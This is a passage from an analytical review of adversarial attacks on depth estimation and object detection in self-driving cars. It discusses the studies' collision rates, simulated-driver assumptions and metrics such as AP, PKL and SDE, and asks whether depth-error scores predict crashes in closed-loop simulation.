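A driver can judge the gap through the windscreen without the car's sensors. To absorb the error, the driver has to notice that something is wrong and brake while there is still room.

The simulated driver in Zhou and colleagues' study responds 2.5 s after a warning, sudden acceleration, hard braking, a speed more than 10% above the set speed, or a gap of less than one vehicle length. It also responds, after the same delay, if the altered pixels are visible enough on the driver-assistance screen.

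The collision rate depended heavily on how small a change the driver could notice on the screen. By default, the driver noticed an average change of more than 15% in the altered area. At any threshold above 1.5%, the attack caused collisions in 82.6% of runs. The rate fell to 20.4% at a threshold of 1% and to zero at 0.5%. These figures measure how faint the changes were on a screen, not whether someone watching the road would notice the car getting too close.

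The gap condition also triggers too late to help much. A vehicle length is about 4.5 m, and a car closing at more than 1.8 m/s covers that distance before the simulated driver reacts. A real driver would probably brake earlier, but the simulated driver never looks away and notices every anomaly within a hundredth of a second, so its success rate could be too low or too high.

Zhou and colleagues also showed videos of the attack to 30 people in a parked car and asked whether they saw anything that would make them take over. None did for the two faintest versions. Because the car was parked, this again tested whether people could see the altered pixels. 80% of the participants said they would take over when they saw a picture of the large patch from the earlier attack on a truck.

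Chen and colleagues simulated a driver who reacts to the car's behaviour and to traffic but not to the screen. Even with a reaction time of 1 s, the driver prevented only 53% of the accidents caused by the false distance. With 3.5 s, the driver prevented 42%, though the rate did not fall steadily in between. With the usual 2.5 s, the driver braked in only about two thirds of runs, so some of the failures occurred because nothing prompted the driver to react.

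Correct warnings seem to help drivers brake. When Chen and colleagues combined the driver and the command limits with AEB that had the correct distance, the driver braked in 93% of runs, compared with 52% without AEB. An independent sensor can therefore help both by triggering the brakes and by alerting the driver.

Safeguards can also conflict. When Chen and colleagues attacked steering and distance together, the driver alone prevented 69% of accidents, but the driver, command limits and AEB together prevented only 50 to 52%. They attribute the drop to AEB overriding the driver. But the driver and command limits without AEB prevented only 38%, so the drop came with the command limits, and adding AEB reversed part of it. They do not explain why adding the command limits led to more accidents.

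### A collision with a mock car

Zhou and colleagues also tested the attack on a real car that could respond to the false distance. They built a mock lead vehicle from PVC pipe with the dimensions of a BMW and attached a picture of a car's rear. Two remote-controlled robots moved it. The test car, a Lexus, approached from 50 m with its cruise control set to 28 mph.

Without the attack, openpilot recognised the mock vehicle and followed it safely at about 5 mph. With the attack, the Lexus kept going and hit it, although AEB was active. The warning came 1.5 to 2.2 s before impact, less than the 2.5 s that Zhou and colleagues assume a driver needs to react.

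The last 1.5 s before impact should have been just enough time for AEB to prevent the crash. A car doing 28 mph behind one doing 5 mph needs a gap of about 14 m to slow to the same speed without hitting it, assuming a half-second delay and braking at 6 m/s². At steady speeds, the gap 1.5 s before impact would be about 15 m. AEB must therefore have braked too late, too gently or not at all. The study does not report the braking or the speed at impact.

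The mock vehicle may be part of the reason. Plastic pipe reflects radar much more weakly than a metal car body, so if the AEB used radar, it may not have recognised the mock vehicle as it would a real car. Zhou and colleagues do not specify which sensors it used. The test does show that a false distance can make a real car running openpilot drive into an object it would otherwise follow. To test whether factory AEB would absorb the error, researchers would need a target that resembles a real car on both radar and camera.

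## Do depth-error scores predict what happens in whole-vehicle simulations?

Depth-error scores are poor predictors of what a car does in simulation. Two studies of attacks on depth networks, π-Jack and LensAttack, also ran driving simulations, but the car did not act on distances from the attacked networks in either study. In studies of other perception attacks, errors of about half a metre caused hard braking, while attacks that often fooled a detector caused no traffic violations.

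### Crashes in a simulated Tokyo

Zheng, Hu and colleagues tested π-Jack, which places everyday objects where they mislead a depth network, on Autoware, an open-source self-driving system. Their simulator, AWSIM, reproduced the West Shinjuku district of Tokyo. They ran it on empty streets and with 30 other road users:

| Incident | Other traffic | Rate with the attack | Rate without the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
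| Improper lane change | No | 63.4% | 0% |
| Abrupt braking | No | 55.0% | 0% |
| Leaving the course and colliding | No | 23.9% | 0% |
| Collision with a vehicle or pedestrian | Yes | 42.4% | 0% |

They do not report the number of runs, which matters most where the reported incident rate is zero. Thirty runs without an incident, for example, would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%.

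Autoware detected objects with BEVDet, a bird's-eye-view detector that makes its own internal depth estimates. The depth errors in the study come from three other networks, Monodepth2, Depth Hints and ManyDepth. BEVDet does not use their depth maps, so those errors cannot have caused the incidents. The misleading objects may have caused similar errors inside BEVDet, but the study does not report any. The study measured the average depth error of 14.75 m and the collision rate of 42.4% on different networks and in different scenes.

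Many of the depth errors were also for objects that a car would never follow. The median error was 19.7 m for trees and 16.6 m for buildings, compared with 11.2 m for vehicles. In one simulated scene, a ladder made Autoware treat a distant building as an obstacle in the road. The car braked abruptly and another vehicle hit it from behind. BEVDet normally reports vehicles, people, cones and barriers, but not buildings, so either it reported an object that did not exist or another part of Autoware reacted. In another scene, a bin made a distant truck seem to be at the roadside, and the car changed lanes to avoid it.

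Some incidents may have been reactions to the bin or ladder itself. The attack-free runs had no such object beside the road, and a car may slow down or swerve for a bin near its lane even if it locates everything correctly. Zheng and colleagues report no control with randomly placed objects, either here or in the MonoCon test.

The incident rates hardly changed with speed up to 35 m/s and fell slightly above that. This pattern fits false obstacles in the car's path better than late braking as the main cause, because false obstacles can trigger braking or a lane change at any speed. If late braking were the main cause, the rates should have risen steeply with stopping distance. With the delay and deceleration used in earlier examples, a car needs less than 5 m to stop from 5 m/s but about 120 m from 35 m/s.

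Incidents became rarer when the misleading object was effective for less than 100 ms, which is half the roughly 0.2 s of detections a typical tracker needs before it starts a track. But Zheng and colleagues counted only the time the object spent in the part of the image that most influences the target's depth, so the error may have lasted longer.

*RACF* (2026) reports that longer attacks succeeded more often on a small indoor test car that used camera depth to estimate its distance from stop signs. Half-second attacks succeeded 50% of the time, one-second attacks 90%, and three-second attacks 100%.

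### When a tree matters more than a car

A wrong depth estimate moves a point along its camera ray, so an object beside the road also shifts sideways. If the object seems nearer than it is, it also seems closer to the middle of the car's path. The car can therefore mistake a roadside tree for an obstacle in its path, while a much larger depth error on a distant vehicle may not affect braking.

At 13.4 m/s, the simple braking system from the earlier examples brakes for anything that seems to be in its lane and within 26.7 m. The lane is 3.5 m wide, so its edge is 1.75 m from the car's centreline.

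| Object | True position | Estimated distance | Depth error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 25 m ahead, 2.5 m to the right | 15 m | 10 m | Seems 1.5 m to the right, inside the lane, so the car brakes hard |
| Tree | 25 m ahead, 2.5 m to the right | 35 m | 10 m | Seems 3.5 m to the right, so nothing happens |
| Stationary car | 60 m ahead, in the lane | 80 m | 20 m | Too far away to brake for in either case |
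| Stationary car | 26.7 m ahead, in the lane | 32.7 m | 6 m | The car brakes 6 m late and hits it at about 3.4 m/s |

The smallest error causes a crash, while the largest has no effect, at least if it disappears as the car gets closer. Zheng and colleagues report the size of errors but not their direction, and their search maximises the change in depth in either direction, so their scores cannot distinguish the first row from the second.

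The same geometry explains why other false objects do little harm. Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Driving Safety in Vision-Based Autonomous Vehicles*, attacked two 3D detectors that use stereo cameras and passed the resulting boxes to a motion planner. They found that the losses in detection precision and driving safety were "decoupled". Changing the pixels often made the detectors report false objects at the roadside, which lowered AP sharply but seldom affected the planned path.

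### What the lens percentages measure

Zhou, Yan and colleagues report average errors of 11.48% for a concave lens and 29.84% for a convex one in their LensAttack study. These errors measure how far the estimated distance was from the one the attacker intended, not how much the lens changed the estimate, so a lower error means the attacker had better control.

A concave lens forms a small, upright image of the car just in front of the lens, and the camera photographs that image. If a car 1.5 m tall is 12 m from a lens with a focal length of 20 cm, its image is 2.5 cm tall and about 20 cm from the lens. From 12 cm behind the lens, where the camera sits, the image looks as large as a real car about 19 m away. The researchers' model also includes the camera's focal length and gives 17.6 m.

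With this lens and a phone camera, Monodepth2 estimated 16.7 m, compared with 12.7 m without a lens. The lens increased the estimate by 32%, and the error against the intended 17.6 m was 4.9%. A weaker setting, with a 30 cm lens held 4 cm from the camera, had an error of only 0.9%, but it barely changed the estimate. The intended distance was 12.56 m, and the estimate was 12.45 m with the lens and 12.67 m without it.

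Even without a lens, the estimates were 3 to 15% off the true distance, averaging about 8%, so much of the 11.48% error may be Monodepth2's ordinary error. The 29.84% figure leaves out the settings in which blur from the convex lens stopped a 2D detector from finding the car. An attacker who wants to produce a particular distance estimate fails in those settings, but the vehicle may be in more danger when its planner receives no detection of the car than when it receives the wrong position.

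The lens did not always shift depth estimates in the intended direction either. On the test car's camera, with the target 6 m away, the concave lens made it seem nearer in eight of nine settings. Shrinking part of an image in software had little effect. At 60% of its original size, a car should seem 1.7 times as far away to a network that relies on size alone, but Monodepth2's estimate rose only from 14.0 to 14.8 m. This fits the evidence that such networks rely heavily on where a car touches the road.

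These measurements also weaken the earlier inference that a fixed lens leaves the time to collision unchanged. With the 20 cm lens 12 cm from the phone, the estimated distance was 1.32 times the no-lens value at 12 m, 1.37 times at 9 m and 1.00 times at 6 m. As the true gap shrank from 9 to 6 m, the estimate would fall by 6.7 m, so the gap would seem to close more than twice as fast as it really did.

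Zhou and colleagues then simulated the attack in CARLA. The car stopped behind a fire truck without the lens, but braked too late and crashed with it. The researchers took the true depth map from CARLA and edited the values in the area covered by the simulated lens, so no depth network estimated the distance to the truck. They show one crash and do not report a collision rate. The simulation shows how a car can respond when the distance it receives is too long, but it doesn't measure how often a real lens would cause that error.

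### Equal averages, different effects

The scores in these studies measure different things:

| Measure | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Mean depth error | Average change in depth over the object's pixels | Direction, and whether the whole object moved or only part of it |
| Share of the object affected | Pixels whose depth changed by more than a set amount | Direction, and how far beyond that amount they moved |
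| Target loss | Objects that the detector finds without the attack and misses with it | Where the remaining boxes are, and when in the approach the losses occur |
| AP | Detection accuracy across all objects and confidence levels | Whether a failed detection was missing or misplaced, and whether it mattered to the car |
| Incident rate | Runs with a crash, hard braking or another set event | Which error caused the event, and at which stage |

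Two attacks on a stationary car in the lane can have the same mean depth error, here 6 m, but affect braking differently. The first moves every pixel 6 m back. A pseudo-LiDAR detector that still finds the car will place it 6 m too far away, and a vehicle with the simple braking system will hit it, as in the last row of the earlier example. The second moves 30% of the pixels 20 m back. If the detector fits its box to the undisturbed points, the vehicle brakes in time, but if the split point cloud makes the detector miss the car, the vehicle doesn't brake at all. Ranking the attacks by the share of the object affected would make the first one worse, at 100% against 30%, which is the wrong order if the second causes target loss. Cheng and colleagues found a similar mismatch, with the most target losses on the network that had the smallest mean error.

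An experiment in *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* shows that the size of an error can be only loosely related to braking. The researchers switched off parts of their camouflage attack one at a time and ran the detected boxes through two sets of tracking, prediction and planning software. They counted a deceleration of at least 3 m/s² as hard braking. The detector was BEVDet, as in the Autoware simulation.

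| Version of the attack | Average shift of the box in the last frame | Hard braking, first set | Hard braking, second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.68 m | 57.5% | 65.0% |
| Without the requirement that the shift grow in even steps | 0.51 m | 26.7% | 41.7% |
| Without selecting scenes with a large change in viewing angle | 0.48 m | 35.0% | 51.7% |
| Without random variations in the vehicle's pose | 0.43 m | 46.7% | 48.3% |
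| Without the aim of moving the box | 0.12 m | 15.8% | 23.3% |

The two extreme versions rank as expected, but the three middle ones do not. Among those three, the smallest shift caused the most braking and the largest caused the least in the first set of software. Evenly sized steps probably matter because a tracker turns them into a steady speed towards the car's path. The software also mattered, as the version without scene selection caused hard braking in 35% of cases with one set and 52% with the other.

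All these shifts are small for depth attacks. If a car 1.8 m wide appears 0.5 m to the side of its true position, its box still has an IoU of about 0.57 and counts as correct at the looser threshold. AP at that threshold could therefore stay the same while the attacked vehicle brakes hard for no reason. However, the study used recorded drives, so braking did not change the later camera images.

### Attacks that succeed on a detector and fail on the car

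Closed-loop tests, in which the car's actions change its later images, are still uncommon for perception attacks. *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (2026), a review of these attacks, finds that researchers mostly test single components.

An attack's effect on a perception model can differ greatly from its effect on the whole vehicle. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) filmed printed stop signs carrying five published attacks and measured how often detectors missed them at each distance. They then used these rates in a closed-loop simulation with a tracker, planner and controller. The average miss rate was as high as 71.2%, but the car never ran a stop sign in ten runs each at 25, 30 and 35 mph.

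The attacks failed because they worked at the wrong distances. One attack had an average miss rate of 53.1%, but between 15 and 20 m the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames. At 30 mph the car needed about 15 m to brake, so the tracker was already tracking the sign when the car had to start braking. After Wang, Luo and colleagues redesigned the attacks around the car's braking distance, violations rose by about 70 percentage points.

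The 71.2% mostly reflects the detector's short range. It is an average over nine distance intervals from 4 to 45 m, and in five of them the detector never found even an unaltered sign. By the same calculation, the unaltered sign has a miss rate of 66.4%, so the attack added only about five percentage points. *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by excluding objects that the detector misses without an attack. It also reports errors in each box's position, size and heading, although its detectors are laser-based.

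Simplified software can also exaggerate an attack's effect. *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) discusses an attack that relies on small errors in a parked car's position growing into a large error in its predicted path. Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software, does not predict paths for static objects, so the position errors would not grow in this way.

Position errors can still cause dangerous driving in closed-loop simulation, even if the detector never loses the other vehicle. In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026), the attacker corrupts laser data that vehicles share with each other. In CARLA, false positions made the victim brake needlessly on 9 of 12 roads, where it lost about half its speed within a second. In another scenario, the attack made a stopped vehicle that was partly blocking the lane appear to be out of the way. The victim braked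 late in 4 of 10 runs, and the time to collision fell from 2.6 s to below 1.5 s. The attack did not involve a camera or a depth network.

### Scores based on driving

Ordinary detection scores predict driving better when nobody is attacking. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, put 16 laser-based detectors into the same simulated car and compared their scores with how the car drove. The correlation between average precision (AP) and the number of collisions had a magnitude of 0.90. Giving nearby objects more weight raised this to 0.955. The average difference between paths planned from detected objects and from true objects had a weaker correlation, 0.77, even though this measure seems closer to driving.

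This is consistent with the decoupling that Zhang, Lou and colleagues found. A generally weaker detector makes more mistakes everywhere, including in front of the car, so its AP falls as its collisions rise. An attack can concentrate its errors on one important object, or on many that do not matter. A score that ranks ordinary detectors well may therefore fail to rank attacks.

Planning KL-divergence (PKL), from *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020), measures how much a planner's probability distribution over where the car will go changes when the planner is given the detected objects instead of the true ones. An error that barely changes this distribution would score close to zero, while one that makes a tree seem to stand in the lane would score highly. *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (Guo, Caesar and colleagues, 2020) applied PKL to every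 entry in the nuScenes detection challenge and found that the results agreed only partly with AP.

PKL's weakness is that it treats a larger change of plan as a worse one, an assumption that *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) criticises. Braking for a tree and failing to brake for a car may change the plan by the same amount, but the second is usually more dangerous. PKL also depends on the planner, and the camouflage results show how differently two planners can respond to the same boxes.

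Support distance error (SDE), from *Revisiting 3D Object Detection From an Egocentric Perspective* (2021), compares the true and estimated distances to an object's boundary, lengthwise and sideways, and takes the larger error. It can be calculated without a planner. Distance to the boundary suits braking better than distance to the centre. Suppose an attack leaves half of a car's rear at 7 m and moves the other half to 14 m, and the detector stretches one box across both. The near side of the box is still at 7 m, so the lengthwise error is about zero, although AP would count the car as missed. SDE can be calculated only when the detector outputs a box, so researchers would also have to report target loss.

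*LET-3D-AP*, the score that tolerates lengthwise errors, has a stricter variant that gives partial credit. With a tolerance of 10%, a box that is 2 m off for a car at 50 m counts as 0.6 of a correct detection and 0.4 of a false alarm. This would separate small errors from large ones, but like the original score, the variant ignores whether the box is too near or too far.

No published study appears to have applied PKL, SDE or LET-3D-AP to detections made from attacked depth estimates. All three metrics work on recorded scenes, so researchers could start with the 100 KITTI scenes in which Cheng and colleagues pasted a car bearing an adversarial patch at a known distance.

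A score that measures something close to driving can still fail to predict crashes in a closed-loop simulation. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) found no significant relationship between a planner's distance from a recorded path and its driving score in simulation. A composite score called PDMS predicted the driving score much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight planners. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026), one kind of extra training data gave a planner its lowest collision rate on replayed adversarial scenes, but in a closed loop the planner crashed in 38.8% of cases, compared with 37.5% before the extra training.

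A direct test for depth attacks would need a simulated car whose detector receives its point cloud from the attacked depth network. Researchers would run each attack at several strengths and from several starting distances, record the signed depth error and the detected box in every frame, and check which score best predicts which runs end in a crash. The openpilot studies come closest because they report both distance errors and collisions, but openpilot estimates the lead vehicle's distance without a depth map.
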